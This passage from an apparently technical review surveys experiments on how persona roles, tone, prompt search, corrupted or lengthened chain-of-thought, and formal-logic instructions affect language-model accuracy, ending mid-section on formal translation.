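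Some smaller models were more sensitive to the assigned role. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy with the worst role was 71% of accuracy with the best, compared with 93% for the 70B model. In one published reply, the 8B model played a kindergartener and declined to find the distance between two points, with the explanation that its teacher had taught it only the numbers 1 to 10. This refusal fit the role, so it is not evidence of whether the model could find the distance. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) also reports that the effects of roles on GSM8K peaked in models with seven billion parameters and shrank almost to noise at 14 billion.

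Oh and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes models less sensitive to roles. For Qwen3-32B, which was trained this way, accuracy with the worst role was 97% of accuracy with the best. Their controlled experiment supports the idea only weakly. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, the ratio of worst-role to best-role accuracy on MATH problems rose from 62% to 68%. It reached 82% when they also varied the roles during training.

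An expert role can also lower accuracy. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with short expert roles and to 66.3% with long ones. In a separate test where a language model graded open-ended answers out of ten, expert roles lowered the average mathematics score by 0.1 and raised the reasoning score by 0.4. One problem was to find the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a role, Mistral-7B correctly explained that only a double one falls short, so the answer is 35/36. When given the role of a mathematics expert, it wrongly counted nine outcomes that fall short.

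### Famous phrases and the best of many

Emotional appeals such as "This is very important to my career", which researchers wrote and tested on a range of tasks, became popular in 2023. So did "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which came from an automated search in which a language model proposed instructions and researchers kept those that scored well. Because that phrase also tells the model to work step by step, its success isn't good evidence that "take a deep breath" helps.

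Picking the best of many phrases overstates its effect because the winner is usually lucky as well as good. Suppose $k$ phrases are equally effective, and any two of them produce different results on a share $d$ of $n$ questions. The best will then beat the average by roughly

$$c_k \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}},$$

where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With 200 questions and $d = 0.20$, the best of 16 phrases will appear to be four points better than average, and the best of 1,000 about seven. On new questions this advantage disappears.

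Oh and colleagues tested 16 roles. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, Llama 3.3 70B did best in the "clever and witty" role, scoring 28.0%, about four points above the average for all 16 roles. On the 500 MATH problems, the same role scored half a point above average.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, worked out when an automated search can find a better prompt. Suppose the researchers try $N$ prompts on a problem and sample $M$ answers with each. If a prompt's true success rate is $p$, write $v$ for the average of $p(1-p)$ over the prompts and $s^2$ for the variance of their true success rates. The expected variance of the measured scores is

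$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{v}{M} + s^2.$$

The first term is luck in the sampled answers, and the second is the real difference between prompts. The real differences were large on a test of following formatting rules, but luck was the larger term on AIME problems. Prompts that helped on one problem tended to hurt on another, so their averages became more alike as the researchers added problems.

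The search used one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write prompts for another and rewarded prompts that led to correct answers. The researchers ran it on 2024 AIME problems and tested the resulting prompts on the 2025 contest. The model scored 47.0% without an optimised prompt and 47.2% with one found by searching over all 30 problems. That prompt asked for a "precise, and rigorous problem solver" and required a justification for every step.

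Searches on a single problem mostly found prompts that suited that problem. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, two such searches raised the score on the chosen problem by 25 and 29 points, but accuracy on the 2025 contest fell from 35.6% to 34.6% and 34.1%.

The best prompt came from a search on two problems for which the choice of prompt made a real difference. It asked for "raw, unfiltered" thoughts, including doubts and dead ends, and told the model to be verbose. It raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on the 2025 contest to 54.0% and also improved accuracy on three other contests. A search on another pair of problems produced a prompt that banned formal logic and mathematical notation, and it scored 50.1%. Prompts that asked for messy reasoning did better than one that asked for rigour, but they also changed the method and probably the length of the reasoning, so the gain can't be attributed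 to an informal tone.

### Tone and output length

The politeness tests come closest to separating tone from length, because they allowed only a letter as the answer. GPT-4o has no hidden reasoning, so an insult could not have made it reason for longer. In the 570-question test, only the threat made this model's accuracy significantly different from neutral, lowering it by two points. Tone may therefore slightly lower accuracy without changing the length of the reasoning, although the significance test was across runs. The small effect fits Greenblatt's finding that announcing extra space to think made little or no difference when he didn't supply the space.

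Results from models with hidden reasoning are harder to interpret, because a one-letter reply can follow a long chain of thought. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone changes how much reasoning a model does. They found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's response times varied by as much as 40% between tones, but they did not report token counts, and response times also depend on how busy the servers are. A role can change the amount of reasoning. In *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* (2026), a model given a role designed to make it doubt itself used about 20,600 hidden reasoning tokens on a single subtraction.

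The main results of Oh and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues include accuracy but not output length. Hu and colleagues found that models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 improved on reasoning, coding and science when given any role, even an irrelevant one. They attribute this to the longer prompt, which they think strengthens the chain of thought. Padding the prompt with the same amount of neutral text and counting the tokens the model writes would help test that explanation.

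## Experiments that rewrite or corrupt the reasoning

When an experiment changes only the prompt, the model's method and the length of its answer can change along with its tone. Researchers can avoid this by editing the reasoning text directly. They have cut it short, reworded it, padded it and put mistakes in it to see how the answers changed. Some edited the model's reasoning about the question at hand, some the worked examples in the prompt, and others the text used to train the model. The same error can be harmful in one of these places and nearly harmless in another.

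### Editing the reasoning about the current question

Most later work builds on four tests from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The tests used a chat model with 175 billion parameters, which answered multiple-choice questions from eight sets after a chain of thought that averaged four sentences.

| Edit to the reasoning | What the test isolates | Result |
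|---|---|---|
| Cut it off after each sentence | Whether the remaining sentences affect the answer | Reasoning changed over 60% of answers in algebra, under 10% on three sets of school science questions |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | Whether the model uses what its steps state | Much the same ranking of tasks |
| Have another model reword the opening sentences | Whether the exact wording matters | Almost no change in accuracy |
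| Replace it with dots | Whether extra computation is enough | No gain |

One algebra question shows how an inserted mistake can affect the final answer. In an imaginary population, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then replaced the second sentence of its reasoning with one that changed the 24% to 20%. Continuing from that sentence, the model got 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. When an inserted mistake doesn't change the answer, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the faulty sentence or corrected the mistake.

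The rewording test is the most direct evidence on whether the style of the written reasoning matters. The model that did the rewording never saw the question, so it could not add a better solution. Since accuracy barely changed, the benefit of reasoning probably did not come from the original's particular wording. The test did not compare formal reasoning with casual reasoning, because the reworded text was still ordinary explanatory prose. Lanham and colleagues mention the idea that careful-sounding text might lead a model to imitate a more cautious writer, but they did not pursue it because Wei and colleagues had already found evidence against it.

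A model's answers can also depend on its reasoning without becoming much more accurate. Answers to a set of logic questions from China's civil service exam depended on the reasoning more than answers to any other set except algebra. Yet reasoning raised accuracy on the logic questions only from 42% to 43%, while it raised accuracy in algebra from 28% to 43%. On the logic questions, reasoning must have spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected.

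These results describe a 2023 model. The result for dots no longer holds for all models, since Claude Opus 4.5 and some others do gain from filler tokens. Dependence on the reasoning also varied with the model's ability. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's, presumably because the larger model could more often answer without reasoning.

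### Worked examples with faulty logic

Errors in worked examples do much less damage. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote Wei and colleagues' examples so that the reasoning made no sense but still ended in the right answer. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

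The researchers tested several kinds of damage on 800 GSM8K questions, using the same version of GPT-3 as Kojima and colleagues.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 15.4% |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5% |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5% |
| Valid reasoning with its parts in scrambled order | 23.1% |
| Reasoning about some other problem | 11.0% |

Wang and colleagues report that invalid examples kept 81% of the accuracy of valid ones. The invalid examples kept 73% of the valid examples' gain over the score without any reasoning. The nine-point loss is well beyond chance. On 196 questions, only one of the two prompts led to a correct answer, and on 134 of those it was the prompt with valid examples, so McNemar's statistic is $72^2/196 \approx 26$.

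Critics objected that such findings came from a few fairly easy tasks. In response, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, tested one model, OpenAI's Codex, on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. One task asks for the value of "not ((not not True))", which is False. In their invalid example, the reasoning was that English does not permit multiple negatives, so "not not True" became "not True", and the same step was repeated to reach False. Averaged over all the tasks, Codex scored highest with valid examples, slightly lower with invalid ones, and lowest with examples that gave only answers.

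While preparing the test, Schaeffer and colleagues found that published examples for at least three of the tasks already contained errors. One gave the product of −61 and −3 as 123 instead of 183. The model had been doing well with these examples before the researchers deliberately added errors.

A model probably takes mostly a format from the examples: restate the quantities, combine them one step at a time, and finish with the answer. It then fills in that format with its own steps, using arithmetic it learned in training. This would reconcile these results with the evidence that the content of reasoning matters. Wang and colleagues read what the model wrote after invalid examples and found that it had not copied the faulty reasoning about Leah's chocolates, and that its correct answers almost always followed from valid steps.

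This explanation also fits the two worst results in the table, where the examples set a bad format. When the examples paired questions with reasoning about other problems, such as the question about chocolates with a solution about the length of Patricia's hair, the model wrote irrelevant reasoning on 15 of the 20 questions that the researchers checked. None of the changes significantly affected Flan-PaLM, a Google model that had little left to learn from the examples because it was already trained on step-by-step arithmetic.

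An error in the reasoning about the current question can lower accuracy, because the model uses that reasoning as input when it produces the answer. Wang and Reid gave models a partial solution to each GSM8K problem and swapped one correct step for an incorrect one. Accuracy fell by about 5 to 7 points for Qwen models and by as much as 20 for Mistral-7B and some other small models.

Models can copy an example's content as well as its format. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that reasoning models sometimes copied intermediate steps, and even the conclusion, from an example whose wording resembled the question.

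### Longer examples and a request for more steps

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, concluded that the length of the reasoning matters more than its accuracy. They used GPT-4 to lengthen worked examples without adding facts about the problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K then rose from 64.7% to 70.1% with handwritten examples, and from 65.8% to 78.8% with automatically generated ones.

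In another test, adding only the instruction "you must think more steps" to "Let's think step by step" raised the GSM8K score from 64.1% to 76.1%. This is one of the largest reported gains from asking a model that already reasons to reason more. The instruction also helped on four of the other seven question sets and made no difference on the remaining three.

However, the experiments do not isolate the effect of length. The added steps included writing an equation, checking the answer and restating the current situation. In a puzzle about a coin that several people may flip, the longer examples repeated which side was up after each person's turn. This running record, like the one a model needs for the shell game, is useful even though it adds no new facts. The instruction to think more steps could also have changed the content of the reasoning as well as its length. Jin and colleagues also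 reported results for the number of added steps that worked best on each set, which makes the gains from longer examples look larger than they would on new questions.

Their evidence that accuracy matters little comes from examples with a single mistake. One example states that 10 + 8 = 48, but the next sentence gives the correct sum, 10 + 38 = 48, so the mistake unsurprisingly did little harm. Mistakes did more damage on the coin puzzle, where one wrong step often invalidated the whole chain of reasoning.

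### Training on wrong or irrelevant reasoning

Bad reasoning in training data might do lasting damage, because training changes the model itself. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) corrupted 4,618 long solutions written by a reasoning model in various ways, then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

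| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

Solutions with wrong answers were nearly as useful as correct ones. The 3.2-point loss is uncertain, because 2.5 of those points come from three problems on the 30-question AIME. A long solution with a wrong answer can still contain many correct steps and sensible checks for the model to imitate.

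Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content does not, but they use "content" to mean only what individual steps state. Whether each step follows from the last is also part of the reasoning's content, rather than its tone, and disrupting those connections removed the entire benefit of training. The numbers also matter, since the model could apparently rely on its own arithmetic when some digits were random but became almost useless when all of them were.

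The models trained on disrupted solutions produced careful-looking text but poor results. After training on shuffled steps, more than 92% of the model's responses opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. A model trained on solutions with two-thirds of the steps deleted used such words 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but its average accuracy was 53.5%, lower than before training. In contrast, training on otherwise intact solutions with every such phrase removed preserved about two-thirds of the gain.

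In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through mazes, a task in which a program can check every step. The training data included records of the squares a standard search algorithm had examined. For some models, the researchers swapped these records between mazes, so that each question was paired with the record of a search through a different maze.

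On new mazes of the same type, a model trained on solutions alone succeeded 10.0% of the time. Adding the correct search records to the training data raised this to 79.9%, and adding the swapped ones raised it to 83.3%. Among models trained on a more irregular type of maze, those given swapped records succeeded 89.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for those given correct records. A second training run from a different random start narrowed the gap to 86.8% versus 64.9%. Further reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct records from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with an error-free search record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

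Nobody has established why irrelevant records helped so much. They may have worked partly as filler that let the model do more computation. *State over Tokens* (2025) suggests more generally that reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next, in a form that need not match their meaning in English.

The paper's 2026 revision makes the result look less general. It adds a test on Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on ordinary text. The researchers trained it on 50,000 mazes with the search records written in English. On mazes with many long corridors, it succeeded 78.2% of the time after training on solutions alone, 99.3% with correct records and 76.6% with swapped ones. On open, cave-like mazes, the figures were 61.5%, 53.4% and 38.1%. Swapped records beat solutions alone on only one of five types of maze, by half a percentage point.

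Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the earlier ones, because the model trained on swapped records still did far better than it had before any training on mazes. However, the model trained on solutions alone also did far better than before. For a model already trained on language, correct reasoning clearly helped on the corridor mazes, but irrelevant reasoning gave no improvement over training on solutions alone.

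### The same plan at two lengths

Wang and Reid tried to vary length while keeping the content of the reasoning the same, which Jin and colleagues had not managed to do. For their first experiment, they collected many ordinary answers to the same questions from each of 25 models and looked for pairs in which one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other but followed the same plan. A Qwen language model checked whether the plans matched, using text with the numbers masked. Claude Opus 4.8 later repeated this check on 6,065 pairs, including all those in which one answer was right and the other wrong.

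The table gives the accuracy of the longer answers minus that of the shorter ones on 500 MATH problems, in percentage points.

| Models | Pairs chosen by Qwen judge | Pairs chosen by Claude judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillations | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 | −2.4 |

The distillations are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. For the other reasoning models, length made almost no difference once the plan was fixed. The 95% interval, from −1.0 to 0.0, rules out a meaningful benefit on these problems. Other teams' models, trained from R1 with the same base and recipe, showed no benefit either, so Wang and Reid attribute the gain to something specific to DeepSeek's released models.

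On the easier problems of GSM8K, longer answers helped some models that had no reasoning training. Mistral-7B gained 7.9 points. On MATH, the effect for this group was close to zero with one of the two judges and significantly negative with the other.

Wang and Reid had a language model label the extra text in the longer answers. The model was not told which answers were correct. Elaboration and restatement were no more common when the longer answer won than when it lost. Checking was more common in longer answers that won, both for the DeepSeek distillations and for the other reasoning models. For the distillations, substituting a result back into the problem was also more common in longer answers that won.

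This is good evidence that wordiness does not make answers more accurate. It is weaker evidence that checking does, since a model might be more likely to verify an answer when the solution has gone smoothly. The chemistry experiment also showed that asking a model to check its work may not produce a useful check.

### The same calculation in few words and many

The second experiment used rewritten reasoning, which allows more control. In one problem, a boy has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and then doubles what is left. The model being tested first solves it: 6 + 8 = 14, 14 − 5 = 9, and 9 × 2 = 18. Software converts this solution into a graph of three operations, each depending on the one before. A language model then writes a short version, containing only the three equations, and a long version in full sentences, beginning "Starting from the initial count, we have six toys". Two automatic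 checkers test whether each version preserves the original reasoning.

Before the model under test sees either version, software masks all its numbers. The short version becomes

$$\square + \square = \square, \qquad \square - \square = \square, \qquad \square \times \square = \square.$$

The long version of the reasoning still says that the boy acquires toys and gives toys away, and that a count is doubled. The model receives the question with its numbers intact, followed by one of the versions and the words "The answer is". It then has to produce the correct answer, 18.

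Masking prevents the model from copying the answer, but it also makes the versions less closely matched. The long version keeps the word "doubled" while the short one loses the 2, so the long version contains more information. In a harsher masking test on four sets of arithmetic and mathematics problems, the advantage of long versions was typically 3.2 times as large. Wang and Reid take this as a sign that the prose itself carries useful structure. They also acknowledge that masking leaves the short versions nearly uninformative, which might account for much of the increase.

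With the language model as checker, long versions typically raised accuracy by one to four points. Across four models and eight sets of questions, the long version did better in 25 of the 32 combinations according to at least one checker. That is only about four more than would be expected if each checker's result were a coin toss. Both checkers could handle 20 of the combinations, and three-quarters of those would pass by luck. Only the language model could handle the other 12, and half of those would pass, for a total of 21.

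The choice of checker could reverse a result. For Qwen3-30B on GSM8K, the long versions were 2.1 points better among rewrites that the algorithmic checker accepted and 1.9 points worse among those that the language-model checker accepted. Both differences were statistically significant. On the coin puzzle, the effects ranged from a loss of 20.6 points for Qwen3-30B to a gain of 16.4 for Qwen3-32B.

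### Padding, compression and the limits of the evidence

A separate test on GSM8K compared extra reasoning text with extra words of any sort. A Qwen model rewrote the correct solution to each problem at several lengths, leaving out the final derivation. The shortest version averaged 19 words and a medium one 139. A padded version added fluent text with no reasoning to the shortest one, for a total of about 119 words.

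| Model | Padded version compared with shortest | Medium version compared with padded |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Wang and Reid report that padding recovered none of the benefit of longer reasoning, but this is true of only five of the models. Mistral-7B gained a significant 4.9 points from padding, about a sixth of its total gain from the medium version. The researchers intended the padding to be as long as their longest version, which averaged 285 words, but it was not, so the test shows little about padding of that length. Still, at roughly equal length, every model did better with text that contained reasoning than with text that didn't.

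Most of the benefit came from the shortest version, which had 19 words. It raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over an immediate answer, depending on the model. In another test, the researchers compressed a model's own 300-word reasoning to about 27 words and detected no loss of accuracy. But they used only 300 questions. If the two versions gave different results on 10% of them, the test could reliably detect only a loss of about five points or more.

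The rewriting experiment used Qwen models for three of the four models tested, one of the checkers and the main source of rewrites. That checker agreed with a Claude model on 88% of GSM8K rewrites, but much of this agreement would occur by chance because both accepted most rewrites. Their agreement was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison of natural answers covers many other model families and involves no rewriting, so it is stronger evidence that extra words alone do little to improve a reasoning model's answers.

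## Asking for formal logic: a change of standard and of notation

In the rewriting experiments, rewording the reasoning did not change the right answer to any question. An instruction to "use strict logic" can change the right answer, because the same premises sometimes support different conclusions in formal logic than in everyday reasoning. The instruction may also lead the model to write in symbols, or to produce formulas that a separate program can check.

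### Validity and everyday acceptability

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. People usually apply a different standard in conversation, and an argument can meet either standard while failing the other.

The argument "Paris is not in Spain. Therefore, if Paris is in Spain, my car is blue" is valid in classical logic, which treats "if A then B" as meaning "either A is false or B is true". The premise makes A false, so the conclusion is true whatever color the car is. Most people reject the argument because the car has nothing to do with Paris.

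Nearly everyone accepts the inference from "You may have cake or fruit" to "You may have cake", but it is not valid in the standard logic of permission. In that logic, "you may do X" means that at least one permitted option includes X. If fruit is the only permitted dessert, "you may have cake or fruit" is still true, because eating fruit counts as eating cake or fruit, but "you may have cake" is false.

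Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested whether models follow formal logic or everyday judgment. They wrote 200 short arguments, 20 for each of ten inference patterns, and asked seven open models to answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined" to whether the conclusion followed. Logic and everyday judgment agree on four of the patterns and conflict on six, including the two above. In another of the six, the premise is "you must tell the truth" and the conclusion is "you must tell the truth or lie", an inference that is valid in the standard logic of obligation.

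The researchers defined a formalist-bias score on the set $G$ of 120 arguments where the standards conflict. For argument $i$, write $f_i$ for the formally correct answer, $e_i$ for the everyday answer and $\hat{y}_i$ for the model's answer. Then

$$\text{FB} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{i \in G} \big( \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = f_i] - \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = e_i] \big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of formal answers minus the share of everyday answers. It runs from −1 for a model that always gives the everyday answer to +1 for one that always gives the formal answer, and "undetermined" counts as zero.

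Ozeki and colleagues compared four prompts. The basic prompt named no standard. The formal prompt added "Answer using strict formal logic" and told the model to ignore conversational interpretations. The everyday prompt told the model to answer according to what people would naturally infer. The last prompt told the model to decide whether the two standards differed and then use the more appropriate one. The three non-reasoning models were also told to reason step by step in every condition shown here.

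| Model | Basic | Everyday | Formal | Model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (reasoning) | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (reasoning) | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think (reasoning) | 0.36 | −0.50 | 0.86 | −0.48 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking (reasoning) | 0.45 | −0.52 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | −0.41 | −0.51 | −0.13 | −0.30 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | −0.12 | −0.37 | 0.84 | −0.03 |
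| Qwen3-30B Instruct | −0.27 | −0.65 | 0.95 | −0.25 |

With the basic prompt, the reasoning models tended to give formal answers, while the others tended to give everyday ones. The two Olmo models share a base model, as do the two Qwen models, so the difference within each pair comes from later training.

The formal prompt brought six of the seven models to 0.84 or higher. The everyday prompt lowered every score, but none fell below −0.65, and the two GPT-OSS models split their answers about evenly between the standards. Ozeki and colleagues conclude that it is easier to make models follow formal logic than everyday reasoning. The final scores support this, but all four reasoning models moved further under the everyday prompt. Qwen3-30B Thinking, for example, fell by 0.97 with the everyday prompt and rose by 0.54 with the formal one, because it had started closer to the formal end.

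The answer key is also less certain for everyday reasoning than for formal logic. The researchers based the everyday answers on well-known examples from logic and linguistics, and they leave open how well individual items match people's judgments. One pattern goes from "it might be raining" to "it might not be raining", an inference some people would hesitate to accept. Some of the models' answers that were marked wrong by the everyday standard may therefore be reasonable.

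Whether the formal prompt helped depends on the answer key. On the 120 conflicting arguments, it raised Qwen3-30B Instruct's agreement with the formal key from 32% to 98% and lowered its agreement with the everyday key from 59% to 3%. Neither change shows that the model became better or worse at inference, because the prompt changed the standard it was asked to apply.

That helps a student with a logic textbook, but strict logic would be a nuisance for a shopper who asks a chatbot about a sign that reads "you may pay by card or cash", because it does not allow the conclusion that the shop takes cards. On the four patterns where the standards agree, all four reasoning models already answered every question correctly with the basic prompt. The standards don't conflict in most mathematics problems, so naming one probably does little for them.

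### Belief bias

A model that accepts the step from "cake or fruit" to "cake" is applying a sensible standard, but one that calls the argument about roses and flowers valid because roses really are flowers is making a mistake. This mistake is an example of belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones. The same bias can lead a model to reject a valid argument, such as the argument that dolphins live in the desert because everything with fins lives in the desert and dolphins have fins.

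Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Their prompt already stated that a syllogism is "correct" if the conclusion follows from the premises. They measured belief bias as accuracy on questions where logic and belief agree minus accuracy on questions where they conflict. The bias averaged 10.8 percentage points. It was below two points for four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B, and 31.6 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

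The large gaps are hard to interpret. Half of the syllogisms used nonsense words such as "blargs", and the researchers counted the conclusions of these syllogisms as unbelievable. As a result, a model that answered "incorrect" to everything would get 64 of 82 questions right where logic and belief agree and 20 of 78 where they conflict. That would look like a belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.3 70B answered "correct" for fewer than half of the valid arguments, so some of its gap may come from a general tendency to answer "incorrect".

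Poddar and colleagues also scored the same answers against an answer key that recorded whether each conclusion was believable. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6% on validity and 51.7% on believability. They interpret the lower score as a weakness in understanding natural language, but the prompt asked only about validity, and a model that judged every argument's validity correctly would score 51% on the believability key.

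Adding "Think through step by step" made almost no difference to accuracy in this test. Of 6,720 pairs of answers, 389 had a right answer only without the phrase and 374 only with it. However, the prompt still included an instruction to respond with exactly one word, so models without hidden reasoning may have written no steps.

Belief bias did shrink when models wrote out their reasoning in tests by Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. Their measure, the content effect, compares plausible and implausible conclusions separately for valid and invalid arguments:

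$$\text{CE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{\text{valid, plaus.}} - A_{\text{valid, implaus.}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, implaus.}} - A_{\text{invalid, plaus.}})\big],$$

where $A$ is accuracy on each group. A model that always answered "invalid" would score zero, so this measure does not mistake reluctance for belief bias. For Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 with direct answers to 0.096 with written reasoning, and accuracy on valid arguments with implausible conclusions rose from 61% to 93%. For Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to reason, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

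*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of an instruction to judge form alone. One of its prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and told the model to ignore meaning, realism and plausibility. Each model's score was its accuracy multiplied by one minus its belief bias. Across six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the prompt raised the average score from 58.1 to 72.0. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 50.8 to 81.7, but Mistral-7B's rose only from 30.2 to 34.3.

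The prompt therefore reduced the problem but did not remove it. Because it combined two instructions, the gain may have come entirely from the written steps. Maraia and colleagues instead trained small networks to shift each model's internal state towards the state it has when letters replace the words, as in "All X need Y", and reached an average of 97.0. Their method had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, but its result shows how much of the error the prompt left in place.

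None of these experiments compares a prompt that names the standard with an otherwise identical prompt that does not. The best models may have little left to gain, since they showed almost no belief bias once the prompt explained what "correct" meant.

Ignoring content can lower scores on some logic benchmarks. In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 questions from LogiQA 2.0, which come from China's civil service exam, with the premises removed. It got 52.1% right, against 25% for guessing, so knowledge of the world helps on that test. To remove that advantage, they built a new set of arguments from randomly chosen sentences, so that the correct conclusion is as likely to be false in reality as true. GPT-4 did no better than chance on the new set without the premises. GPT-5.5 scored 88.8% with the premises, which is less impressive than it looks because a simple rule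 that uses only surface features of the question scores 79.6%.

### Symbols with and without a solver

A request for formal logic can also change the notation. In symbols, the argument about roses becomes

$$\forall x\,(\text{Flower}(x) \to \text{Water}(x)), \quad \forall x\,(\text{Rose}(x) \to \text{Water}(x)) \;\;\overset{?}{\vdash}\;\; \forall x\,(\text{Rose}(x) \to \text{Flower}(x)).$$

A model that writes these formulas in its chain of thought still has to work out whether the last one follows from the first two, and it can get this wrong as easily in symbols as in English. If the model instead passes the formulas to a solver, that program searches for a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Here it would find a rose that needs water and is not a flower, and report that the conclusion does not follow.

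The solver's guarantee covers only the formulas it receives. If the model adds "all roses are flowers" as a premise because everyone knows it, the solver will correctly report that the argument is now valid. Belief bias can therefore enter during translation. The model also has to choose whether "you may have cake or fruit" permits each dessert or only guarantees that one of them is allowed, because the solver can't determine this from the formula.

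The choice of notation can determine which standard applies. Ozeki and colleagues published part of a chain of thought in which Qwen3-30B Thinking considered whether "the Eiffel Tower is not in London" implies "if the Eiffel Tower is in London, Socrates was born in Greece". The model wrote the "if" as the arrow of classical logic, rewrote $P \to Q$ as $\neg P \lor Q$, and answered yes. Choosing the arrow ruled out the everyday answer. No program checked any of these steps.

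There is little evidence about formal notation without a solver. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes small models trained on a mixture of ordinary language and logical notation for a competition on judging syllogisms. Their content bias fell considerably, but the best model scored only 27.80%. Because these models were small and trained on the notation, the result is weak evidence about what happens when a user asks a large model to use it.

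In most studies, the model writes something that a program then runs. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, compared ordinary text with three such formats on 66 sets of questions: Python code, input for Z3 (a solver that handles logic and arithmetic), and a constraint program, which lists the unknowns, their possible values and the conditions they must meet. Models had up to three rounds to repair a program. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4o.

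| Questions | Text | Python | Z3 | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all sets | 66.7% | 63.5% | 54.5% | 52.8% |
| GSM8K | 96.7% | 94.6% | 89.3% | 87.6% |
| MATH | 81.3% | 69.3% | 57.9% | 57.7% |
| Putting seven objects in order | 88.8% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 96.8% |
| Law-school logic puzzles | 40.9% | 50.4% | 59.1% | 67.8% |
| Shuffled objects, hard version | 29.5% | 59.0% | 36.0% | 23.5% |
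| Zebra puzzles, hard version | 38.0% | 6.5% | 8.5% | 3.0% |

The formal formats generally fell further behind text as the problems got harder. Z3 was seven points behind on GSM8K and 23 points behind on MATH. On zebra puzzles, which give clues about who lives where and owns what, only 19% of the Python programs and 4% of the constraint programs ran. Z3 programs ran 49% of the time but gave the right answer on only 8.5% of the puzzles, so many must have misstated the problem.

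Formal formats did better where they suited the problem. Constraint programs raised GPT-4o's score on the law-school puzzles by 27 points, and Python doubled its score on the hard shuffling task, where a program can keep track of every swap. The advantage on the law-school puzzles disappeared with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, which scored 92.2% in text and 89.1% with constraints. QwQ-32B also did best in text in the full results, averaging 75.0% against 68.6% for Python, its best formal format, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as an exception to the general advantage of text. A limit of 16,000 tokens may have cut off some of QwQ-32B's programs.

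These comparisons can't show whether symbols help a model reason, because in the text condition the model chose the method and did the final calculation itself, while the other conditions required a working program.

### How translation fails

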